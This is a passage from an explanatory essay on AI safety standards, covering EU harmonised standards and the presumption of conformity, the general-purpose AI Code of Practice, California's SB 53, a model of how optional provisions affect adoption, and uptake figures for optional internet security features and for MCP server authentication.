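5. **Presumption.** Authorities then presume that a provider that follows the cited standard meets the articles it covers. A provider is, roughly, a firm that puts an AI system on the market or into use under its own name.

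Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that the presumption shifts the burden of evidence but leaves the legal duty in place. Suppose the recruitment agency develops its own system for screening job applicants. If it follows a cited standard, it can point to a method that the Commission has already reviewed, whereas it may have to defend a method of its own in detail. Either way, an authority can find that the system breaks the law.

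The Commission's request requires standards to make clear which clauses are necessary to comply with the Act and which are not. A clause that only refers to another standard can't be presented as covering the legal requirements that the other standard addresses. Committees must also avoid chains of references, in which one standard cites a second that cites a third. Without these rules, a provider might have to search several documents to find out what it must do.

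### Why advice can't carry the presumption

The CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) draft shows how the mapping works. The standard covers quality management, meaning the procedures a provider uses to make sure its AI systems meet legal requirements. These are a few of the entries in the draft's annex:

| Subject in the AI Act | Clause of the draft | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Article 17(1)(f): data management | 8.5 | None stated |
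| Article 17(1)(g): risk management | 8.1 | The risk management system must itself comply with Article 9 |
| Article 17(1)(i): reporting serious incidents | 9.5 | None stated |
| Article 17(2): adjusting the system to the provider's size | None | Not covered |

Under the draft, once the Commission has cited the standard, a provider gets the presumption by complying with the "normative clauses" in this table. The annex that contains the table is labelled informative, which makes sense because it only describes the legal effect. That effect comes from the Act and the Commission's citation.

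An informative annex can't be one of the clauses in the table, because it isn't normative. A recommendation is normative, but it can't be in the table either. The presumption is that a firm complying with a clause also meets the legal article the clause covers, which makes sense only if nearly all complying firms do meet the article. A firm can ignore a recommendation and still comply with it, so every firm complies, and the authorities would be presuming that a firm met the law when it might have done nothing.

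The draft's main text contains some recommendations. For example, under clause 10, a provider "should" continually improve its quality management system. Clause 10 also has requirements, such as documenting how the provider manages changes to the system, but the table lists no part of the clause. Under the draft's wording, a provider that neglected those requirements could not claim conformance to the whole standard but could still have the presumption for the articles in the table. The published standard has a different table, so clauses may have been added or removed.

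Annex A of the draft advises providers to identify vulnerable groups, begin consulting the people their systems could harm before design starts, and tell participants what came of the consultation. But the annex is informative, so a provider that consults nobody keeps both its conformance and the presumption. An authority might still use the annex as evidence of good practice after something goes wrong, as OSHA tried to do with ANSI's advice.

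### One standard cited, the others late

The first standard to complete all five steps was EN 18286, the final version of that draft. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026, reported that the rest were still in development:

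| Standard | Subject | Articles of the Act | Status in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Mainly 17 | Cited |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | In development |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality | 10 | In development |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 | In development |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | In development |
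| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | In development |

The Commission first asked for standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. That October, they asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts so that the standards would be available by the last quarter of 2026, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). As issued, the Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so it may need to be extended if any standards slip much further.

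The late standards also helped to delay binding rules by 12 to 16 months, even though no provider has to use these standards. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Rules for uses such as hiring and education will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), the formal text of the same law, cite the late standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected.

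EN 18286 covers how a provider runs its organisation, but the presumption of conformity for risk management, at least in the draft, depends on a risk management system that complies with Article 9. The standard for Article 9 isn't finished, so a provider has to prove compliance with that article in its own way.

These private documents affect legal duties, so people outside the committees want to know how experts write them. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the European Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The record published with the Commission's reply shows that the Ombudsman had found no maladministration.

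### Too vague to verify?

Critics also say that the standards may be too general to show whether a system meets the law. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) examines robustness, roughly a system's ability to keep working well when its inputs or surroundings change. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, but sets no measure or threshold. A European technical report on the robustness of neural networks gives only an overview of methods. The paper argues that providers must therefore interpret the law themselves, and that their choices may be arbitrary.

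Robustness involves two questions, which performance must remain stable and which changes the system must withstand. A filter that protects children from harmful videos should rarely let one through, even if it blocks many harmless ones. A shop that uses cameras to detect theft may accept false alarms to miss fewer thefts. The relevant changes also vary by system. A medical scanner may have to cope with a new machine or a larger patient, while a text classifier has to cope with typing errors. If a standard only required "appropriate" tests, a recruitment agency could test its system against spelling mistakes in CVs and never check whether it could handle foreign qualifications. An assessor might think this inadequate but have no clause to cite.

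Bisconti and Galisai defend general standards. A miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation could be dangerous in medical diagnosis, so no committee can set one threshold for every use of AI. They propose that general standards define the methods and the evidence, and that standards for each sector set the thresholds. A clinical standard could then specify the minimum share of sick patients a system must detect, and a railway standard could use the same tests with different limits.

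The Commission's request contains both sides of this dispute. It calls for "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable, but also for a range of options that providers can choose from according to a system's purpose. Its section on accuracy combines the two by calling for standards under which providers choose, declare and measure their own accuracy levels. An assessor can then verify that a provider declared a miss rate of 2% and achieved it, but a general standard probably can't establish whether 2% is good enough.

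The criticism matters less for quality management than for robustness. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC, a European consumer organisation, welcomed EN 18286 for turning legal requirements into processes that people can verify. ANEC helped write the standard, so it isn't neutral, but an assessor can check whether a provider has a procedure for reporting incidents. For robustness, the presumption would depend on tests that the provider chose itself. Bisconti and Galisai also warn that a vague link between clauses and articles weakens the presumption and increases the risk of litigation.

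Both papers favour a general layer with more specific ones beneath it. Tamponi and colleagues would add a repository of benchmarks and good practice, to which providers could propose new informative methods. This would keep the advice current, but using an informative method can't give a provider the presumption. A provider that used the newest and best test would have to defend it without the presumption, while a competitor that used an older test from a cited standard would have it. Committees would still need a quick way to move proven methods from the repository into the requirements.

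### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The Commission had not requested standards for these models by October 2026 and instead pointed providers to a voluntary Code of Practice. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

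The Code uses neither the IETF's nor ISO's vocabulary. Its commitments and measures mostly describe what signatories "commit to" or "will" do, and it adds some steps that they "are encouraged to" take. It contains several kinds of provision:

| Kind of provision | Example | What a signatory may do |
|---|---|---|
| Binding measure | Send an initial report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach | Nothing else |
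| Binding measure with an exception | Have qualified outside evaluators test the model | Skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if an early search finds no qualified evaluator |
| Binding objective with a choice of method | Protect the model's weights with the listed security measures | Replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective |
| Encouraged step | Publish a summary of the company's copyright policy | Leave it out |

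The choice of security measures resembles the alternative entries in ISO 26262. A company with unusual computer systems can depart from the list, but it still has to keep intruders away from the model. The introduction to the safety chapter goes further and allows for a provider finding a more efficient method with equal or better results. This helps because methods change every few months. It also leaves the Commission's AI Office to judge whether two very different defences are equally good, much as an assessor must judge a substitute under IEC 61508.

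No company has to sign the Code, so "binding" is a slightly misleading word here. Meta declined in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it meets its legal duties. But the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a company that follows every measure could still be in breach of the Act. As the European Parliament's briefing explains, only harmonised standards can provide a presumption of conformity. A signatory that breaks a measure loses an easy way to show compliance, but it hasn't necessarily broken the Act.

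Companies that don't sign the Code must show that they comply by other adequate means. The Commission's guidelines suggest that they compare their measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, so they can end up justifying each departure from a document they rejected. The steps the Code only encourages should add little to that work, since signatories can leave them out too.

### California and the framework a company writes for itself

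California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, makes a company's own safety framework legally enforceable. It requires every large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had annual revenue above $500 million. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security and the use of models inside the company. If the company breaks its own framework, the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

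OSHA lost because it tried to enforce what employers had agreed to only as advice. SB 53 avoids that problem because each company chooses its own wording. But the legislature set few minimum levels of safety, so the strength of the duty depends largely on how the company describes its approach.

Suppose two developers publish these sentences on outside assessment:

- **Developer A.** "We will not release a new frontier model until an outside evaluator has tested it for at least four weeks."
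- **Developer B.** "We may consult outside evaluators where we consider this appropriate."

Each then releases a model after three weeks of outside testing. Developer A has broken its framework and could face a penalty, while Developer B has kept to its own and would have done so even with no testing. Both have described an approach to outside assessment, so B's vagueness probably doesn't breach the duty to cover the subject. A's lawyers would therefore have good reason to suggest the wording "we aim to" for next year's edition.

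The law gives some protection against this. If a company materially changes its framework, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so A could not weaken its promise unnoticed. Companies must not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, though the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Customers and journalists can also compare A's sentence with B's. Even for a company with the minimum revenue of $500 million, a $1 million fine is only 0.2% of a year's revenue, so a firm promise may still be worth making if it wins even one large customer.

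A company can also separate its legal duties from its other promises. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a compliance framework for the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. This lets a company set ambitious goals without making every missed date a possible offence, but readers can't assume that California will enforce promises in the voluntary policy.

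It is hard to tell whether SB 53 has made companies more cautious about making commitments. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, a month after the law took effect, but it cited competitors' behaviour as the reason, and the commitment was in its voluntary policy. A better test would compare successive versions of several companies' legal frameworks and count how often "will" becomes "aim to" or "may".

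The legislature could reduce the incentive without abandoning the idea. It could set a minimum for each subject, such as outside testing before every major release, and penalise companies that fall below it. For promises above the minimum, it could let a company avoid a penalty by promptly disclosing and explaining any departure. Developer A could then keep its four-week rule and, if it stopped after three weeks, publish the reason and be no worse off than a competitor that had promised almost nothing.

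## Effects on adoption and drift

Developer A's lawyers would prefer a vague promise because California can fine the company for breaking a specific one. A company that dislikes a voluntary standard can avoid it more easily, by declining to adopt it. People who favour optional provisions therefore argue that more companies will accept a standard if they can leave out the expensive parts. Opponents argue that conforming products then become so different that a buyer can learn very little from a claim of conformance. Both effects are much harder to measure than to predict in theory.

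### The arithmetic of variation

A standard with k independent yes-or-no options allows 2ᵏ combinations, so ten options allow 1,024. Developers may never build many of these, so which options they adopt is more informative than the number of possible combinations.

Suppose each of the ten options is in 90% of products and firms choose each one independently. A single product has all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Two products picked at random both have a given option with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so they share all ten with probability 0.81¹⁰, or about 12%. For that figure to reach 90%, each option would have to be in about 99.5% of products, which would leave the committee little reason to keep it optional.

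Any two of these products share 8.1 options on average, so by this measure they look quite similar. The 12% figure matters for a feature that works only when both products have every option. If each product can fall back when an option is missing, the average is more useful. For a customer who needs three particular options, 73% of the products (0.9³) are suitable, regardless of how many options the products share with one another.

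The result also depends on the assumption that firms choose each option independently. If 90% of firms took all ten options and the rest took none, uptake of each option would still be 90%, but 81% of pairs of firms would share the full set. Real adoption probably falls between independent and all-or-nothing, since a firm with a large security team tends to take several security options at once.

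Most AI safety provisions, such as the logging standard's quarterly outside reviews, don't have to match between firms. Variation in these provisions harms customers in a different way, because a buyer who sees only the word "conforms" can't tell which of the 1,024 products a firm is selling.

### A model of adoption

Suppose the core of a safety standard adds 5 units of safety at each firm that adopts it, and 80 firms do. The standards committee is considering another safeguard that would add 2 units. If the committee makes the safeguard mandatory, 25 firms will drop the standard. If it makes the safeguard optional, all 80 will stay and 24 of them (30%) will add it.

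| Version of the standard | Firms | Calculation | Total safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core only | 80 | 80 × 5 | 400 |
| Extra mandatory | 55 | 55 × 7 | 385 |
| Extra optional | 80 | 80 × 5 + 24 × 2 | 448 |

The numbers are invented, and other numbers could give a different ranking. Making the extra mandatory instead of optional gains 2 units from each firm that adds it in order to stay and loses 5 from each firm that leaves. Of the 56 firms without the extra, 31 stay and 25 leave, for a gain of 62 and a loss of 125. The committee would break even if only 16 left. In general, if the core is worth c and the extra e, making the extra mandatory produces a net gain when the share of firms without the extra that leave is below e/(c + e), which is two-sevenths here. If the extra were worth 5 units, the limit would rise to a half, and there would be a net gain even with 25 firms leaving.

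The model also assumes that a firm that leaves the standard drops every safety practice it adopted under it. A firm might instead stop claiming conformance but keep most of its logs. If each of the 25 firms that leave kept 3 units of safety, the mandatory version would total 460, more than the optional one.

Adding up units makes no sense when harm depends on the least careful firm. Suppose operators share incident reports over a network, and an intruder who breaks into one operator's system can read everyone's reports. The intruder will choose the weakest operator, so extra safeguards at the others don't help. The weakest operator has 5 units of safety if the extra is optional and 7 if it is mandatory. This is a strong argument for a requirement, provided the network admits only firms that conform. But criminals who want to misuse an AI model can go to one of the 25 firms that left. A stricter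 voluntary standard does little to prevent that, and a law covering every firm would do more.

The optional version also loses its advantage if the certificate doesn't show which firms took the extra. Egyedi's *The Impact of Competing Committee Standards* describes the general problem, which economists call adverse selection. If buyers can't see quality, the supplier of a worse product can win on price because the better supplier has no way to show the difference. In the model, buyers who see only the certificate would expect the average, 5.6 units, so a firm that supplies 7 gets no credit for 1.4 of them and has a reason to drop the extra. If every such firm did, the total would fall from 448 to 400. AIUC-1's optional controls carry this risk for any customer who doesn't ask for the audit report.

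### Do options bring firms in?

Testing the model's first assumption would require comparing adoption of the same standard with and without its options, but committees rarely publish both versions. The closest evidence is suppliers' reports about their customers.

UCIe is a standard for connecting chiplets, small chips that work together inside one package. Its 2.0 release added features for a future market in which companies would buy chiplets from one another. Semiconductor Engineering's *Die-to-die Interconnect Standards In Flux* reported complaints that the release was too heavy, but noted that much of the discussion had missed that many of the new features were optional. Manmeet Walia of Synopsys, which sells UCIe designs, said most customers preferred them to be optional. Walia estimated that 90% of customers didn't care about the features, because they controlled every chiplet in their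 packages.

This fits the claim that options help adoption, but it comes from a vendor, and it doesn't show how many customers would have abandoned UCIe if the features had been mandatory. Some would probably have kept most of the standard and ignored the rest. Synopsys already sells a "Custom" version stripped down to save power, and an Intel engineer said the company modifies one layer of UCIe for its own products. These firms resemble the ones in the model that leave but keep 3 units.

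In the same article, Mick Posner of Cadence, another supplier, called the number of variants a blessing because customers can tailor the design to their needs, and a curse because suppliers have to support them all.

### Incompatible products that met the standard

In *Difficulties implementing standards*, Egyedi and Dahanayake (2003) studied why products that comply with the same standard often fail to work together. They analysed how institutions produce standards and examined three cases: the document formats SGML and XML, the OSI family of network standards, and UML, a notation for diagrams of software. Parallel options were one cause of incompatibility. Others included errors, ambiguities and inconsistencies in the standard's text, and products whose functions deviated from it.

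In *A standard's integrity*, Egyedi and Hudson (2005) use examples from the programming language Java to argue that a compatibility standard's value declines sharply when firms extend it or implement only parts of it, because nobody can be sure that two compliant products will work together. Egyedi's later paper, *Standard-compliant, but incompatible?!* (2007), draws on three case studies and a debate among experts. It concludes that some of the dilemmas have no easy solution but that many of the causes can be addressed, especially in the way committees develop standards. Similarly, engineers at ETSI's testing centre list "inadequate handling of options" as a cause of poor interoperability in *Achieving Interoperable Standards*, along with ambiguous or missing requirements.

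Case studies like these are good evidence that options can make conforming products incompatible. They can't show how often this happens across all standards, or how much of the incompatibility would remain if committees removed every option.

The finding about ambiguity probably applies to AI safety better than the one about parallel options. Clause 1 of the logging standard has no options, but one operator might count every wrong answer that harms a customer as an incident, while another counts only those that lead to a complaint. Both could claim to conform, but their logs would hardly be comparable.

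### Uptake of optional security on the internet

Researchers have much better figures on how many people adopt an optional extension once the core standard is widely used. Internet security features are a useful comparison because, like many AI safeguards, they often cost one party money and protect another.

The domain name system turns a name such as example.org into the address of a machine. DNSSEC, an optional addition, lets computers detect forged answers by checking their signatures. For this to work, the domain's owner has to sign its records and lodge a matching record with the registry above it, a step called secure delegation. The resolver, which looks up names for users, also has to validate the signatures.

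APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) reports that after 20 years, the DNSSEC validation rate had reached 36% in 2025 and the secure delegation rate 7%. Both rates vary widely around these global averages. *Towards an Industry Best Practice for DS Automation* (Jantzen and Thomassen, 2025) gives validation rates from 32% in Asia to 54% in Oceania, with a rise of 15 percentage points in Africa since 2023.

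DNSSEC, too, works only when both sides adopt it. If the two rates were independent and people visited all domains equally often, it would protect 0.36 × 0.07 of lookups, or about one in 40. The true share is probably higher because owners of popular domains sign more often, but either rate alone would greatly overstate it.

Some domain owners publish signing keys without the registry record that makes them useful, so they get no benefit from the work. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that, of 3.9 million ranked domains measured, 268,061 had published signing keys and 203,395 had the registry record. At least 64,666 domains, nearly a quarter of those with keys, therefore lacked the record. The fraction is approximate because, according to the paper, its historical totals don't fully reconcile.

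CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn't Need a Better Story*, by Ramil Mastiyev, attributes the low rate of DNSSEC signing to the work of maintaining it. In August 2026 Mastiyev checked 905 domains in twelve sectors and found DNSSEC on 33.8% of government domains outside the United States and 2.9% of sports brands. Most sectors in the sample had well under 100 domains, so the exact ranking means little, but the gap between top and bottom is large. The largest cloud companies were at 20.4%, behind universities at 24%, so a lack of engineering skill can't be the whole explanation. Owners must replace their keys from time to time, one of those changes depends on the registry, and a mistake can take the domain offline. Several national registries have automated the difficult step, while .com is still waiting for approval.

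An option that is easy to adopt can also have low uptake. HSTS is a short instruction that makes browsers use only encrypted connections to a site. *Operationalising Post Quantum TLS Automated Configuration Profiling and Hybrid PQC Deployment* (2026) found it in only 38.2% of 5,982 server configurations that already used encryption, and described it as arguably the control with the highest impact for the least effort. The configurations came from software repositories, some of them archived, so the figure may not hold for servers in use.

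Other firms turn on a safeguard without letting it block anything. A content security policy lists the places from which a web page may load scripts. A site can enforce the list or use a report-only mode, in which the browser reports violations but allows them. *Fetch Me If You Can* (2026), which reviews earlier measurements, describes a study of 10,000 highly ranked sites between 2012 and 2018. Adoption rose tenfold in two of those years, but 56% of the sites with a policy never left report-only mode. Those sites could still have marked the policy as adopted on a checklist of optional features.

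The same review describes a case where low uptake was not a failure, that of SameSite, a cookie setting that limits what a malicious site can do with a visitor's login to another site. Browser makers decided to apply a fairly protective value whenever a site set none. A study of 500,000 sites found that uptake slowed markedly after that change, and in March 2021 only 18.94% of sites set a value themselves. The rest still got the default, so a few browser makers had protected sites whose owners had done nothing. Under MCP, extensions start switched off, so people who do nothing don't get any protection they offer.

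These figures make the model's 30% uptake look plausible, though perhaps too high for a safeguard that needs constant upkeep. They don't show what would have happened to the web if the safeguards had been compulsory.

### MCP servers without a login

The Model Context Protocol is a closer comparison because it serves AI systems and its optional authentication controls who may use a server's tools, which can include database queries and commands that run on the server. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 services reachable from the internet on 28 April 2026 and over 21,000 by 6 May, but Censys had only begun scanning on 24 April, so part of the rise reflects better detection.

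Censys states that the MCP specification does not require authentication. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, writes that the specification has required OAuth, a standard way to grant a program access to an account, for hosted servers since June 2025. The confusion may stem from the March 2025 version, which made OAuth 2.1 the mandatory framework for authentication over the web, according to *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). That requirement appears to be conditional, meaning that servers that authenticate callers over the web must use OAuth 2.1, but not every server must authenticate them.

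Three other teams have tested servers for open access: Goldberg, in *Exposing the Unseen*, Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, and the security company Wiz, in Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*. Their results differ widely:

| Scan | Servers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sohail | 76, in June 2025 | 7 listed their tools to anyone, and 63 demanded authentication |
| Goldberg | 119, in mid-2025 | All listed their tools to anyone |
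| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973, published in May 2026 | 40.55% had no authentication |
| Padilla | 414, in July 2026 | 91.8% had no OAuth |
| Wiz | Exposed servers in companies' cloud systems | About 70% listed their tools to anyone, and about 42% returned data |

These figures don't form a trend. Sohail found 9% of servers open and Goldberg found 100% at about the same time, probably because Sohail took servers from two public registries while Goldberg searched for exposed machines. Padilla's 91.8% includes servers that use a static token or key instead of OAuth. By the same count, the figure for Zhou and colleagues' sample would be 69.55%, which is still much lower, so the samples must differ as well.

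The 40.55% figure isn't a failure rate either. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues looked at were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them, and Wiz points out that many operators intend anonymous access. A server that reports the weather, for example, doesn't need a login. But the owner of one open server had mistakenly exposed an internal customer database with over 5,000 records of names, email addresses and phone numbers.

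Defaults seem to matter here, as they did with cookies. In Sohail's sample, 53 of the 56 servers on the hosting platform Smithery required authentication, compared with 10 of the 20 elsewhere. Smithery puts its own login in front of the servers it hosts, so operators don't have to set one up. Sohail acknowledges that careful operators may also be more likely to choose Smithery, and 20 servers is a small comparison group.

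Implementing an optional feature does not guarantee that it works. Zhou and colleagues could fully test 119 of the servers that used OAuth, and they found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. Many of the flaws could leak information or let an attacker take over an account.

The scans provide less evidence about whether optional authentication helped MCP spread. The protocol grew very fast without requiring a login, which fits the claim, but it also grew because AI companies supported it and people needed something like it. If a mandatory login had mainly deterred people building demonstrations, the loss to safety would have been small, because those adopters were never worth the model's 5 units each.

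A later requirement might also have missed the servers that most needed it, because a new requirement binds only those who claim conformance to the new version. Wiz reports that nearly all the exposed servers it found still negotiated the original November 2024 version, which had no authentication. Censys found 89.4% of the servers it tested on the March 2025 version. The two companies tested different servers, and their scanners may have requested different versions.

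### What the remedies cost

Committees can limit the harm from variation without making everything mandatory. The table takes a standard with ten options and shows what each remedy does to the number of conforming variants:

| Remedy | Variants | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the options taken | 1,024, but buyers can tell them apart | Somebody has to check the list, and buyers have to read it |
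| Three named profiles, with no other combinations allowed | 3 | Firms with unusual needs fit none of them |
| Three nested levels above the core | 4 | The committee has to rank safeguards that do different jobs |
| Only three options | 8 | The standard loses either safeguards or adopters |
| Dated reviews | 1,024 until the committee acts | Committee time, and less stability for firms |

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and it directly addresses the problem that a certificate doesn't show which firms adopted the optional extension. But a firm can declare a safeguard that barely works, such as a security policy in report-only mode. The chip maker Microchip's *Conformance* page guards against this by requiring anyone who claims conformance to support the mandatory capabilities, and any optional ones they declare, "in the specified manner". If the logging standard had this clause, the recruitment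 agency could declare outside reviews only if it held them every quarter.

A public list would also show attackers which firms lack a safeguard, so some entries may have to be shared only with customers. An MCP registry would reveal little to attackers by showing whether each server requires authentication, because they can find that out with one request. Outside scans can't replace disclosure by the firm. In Sohail's sample, authentication kept the scanner from inspecting the tools on 63 of the 76 servers, so the servers with the best protection were also the hardest to check.

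Named profiles save buyers from reading through lists of options. A committee could define one set of options for chatbots, another for agents and a third for hiring systems, and a hospital or bank could ask for a profile by name. This works if firms within a sector have similar needs. But every sector will want its own profile, and choosing among twenty profiles is not much easier than using a checklist. A committee can reduce the burden on unusual firms by letting them add options to a profile, but it then has to bring back disclosure requirements for the additions.

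Levels are even easier for buyers, because a product at level 3 has everything in levels 1 and 2. Marc Swinnen of Ansys told Semiconductor Engineering that options are manageable with a clear hierarchy, but that if everybody makes "their own smorgasbord", the result is not a standard. However, safety measures often don't form a hierarchy. If level 1 required outside reviews and level 2 required tamper-proof logs, a firm with excellent logs but no reviews would get no credit for its logs. Firms may also choose the cheapest way to reach the next level. Similar names can also confuse buyers. Synopsys calls one version of its design "Compliant" and another "Compatible", and a hurried buyer could easily miss that the second may not meet the specification's limits.

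Cutting options reduces variation fastest, since each cut halves the number of variants. It can also lose more safety than any other remedy. In the adoption model, deleting the optional extra loses 48 units of safety, and making it mandatory loses 63. The best options to cut are those that do the same job, such as two file formats for one log. Dropping one removes a source of incompatibility with little loss of protection.

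Reviews on fixed dates address drift that builds up over time. A review of DNSSEC signing after five years could have asked whether domain owners didn't know about it, didn't need it or couldn't manage the upkeep, and automation might then have come sooner. For a safety option, the committee needs to estimate how many of the firms that haven't adopted it would abandon the standard if it became mandatory. It can't rely on asking them, because firms that dislike the cost have good reason to threaten to leave. It could instead look at how many firms left when earlier options became mandatory, or offer to pay for a trial and see who still refuses. If reviews come too often, firms that expect an option to change or disappear next year have good reason to wait before adopting it.
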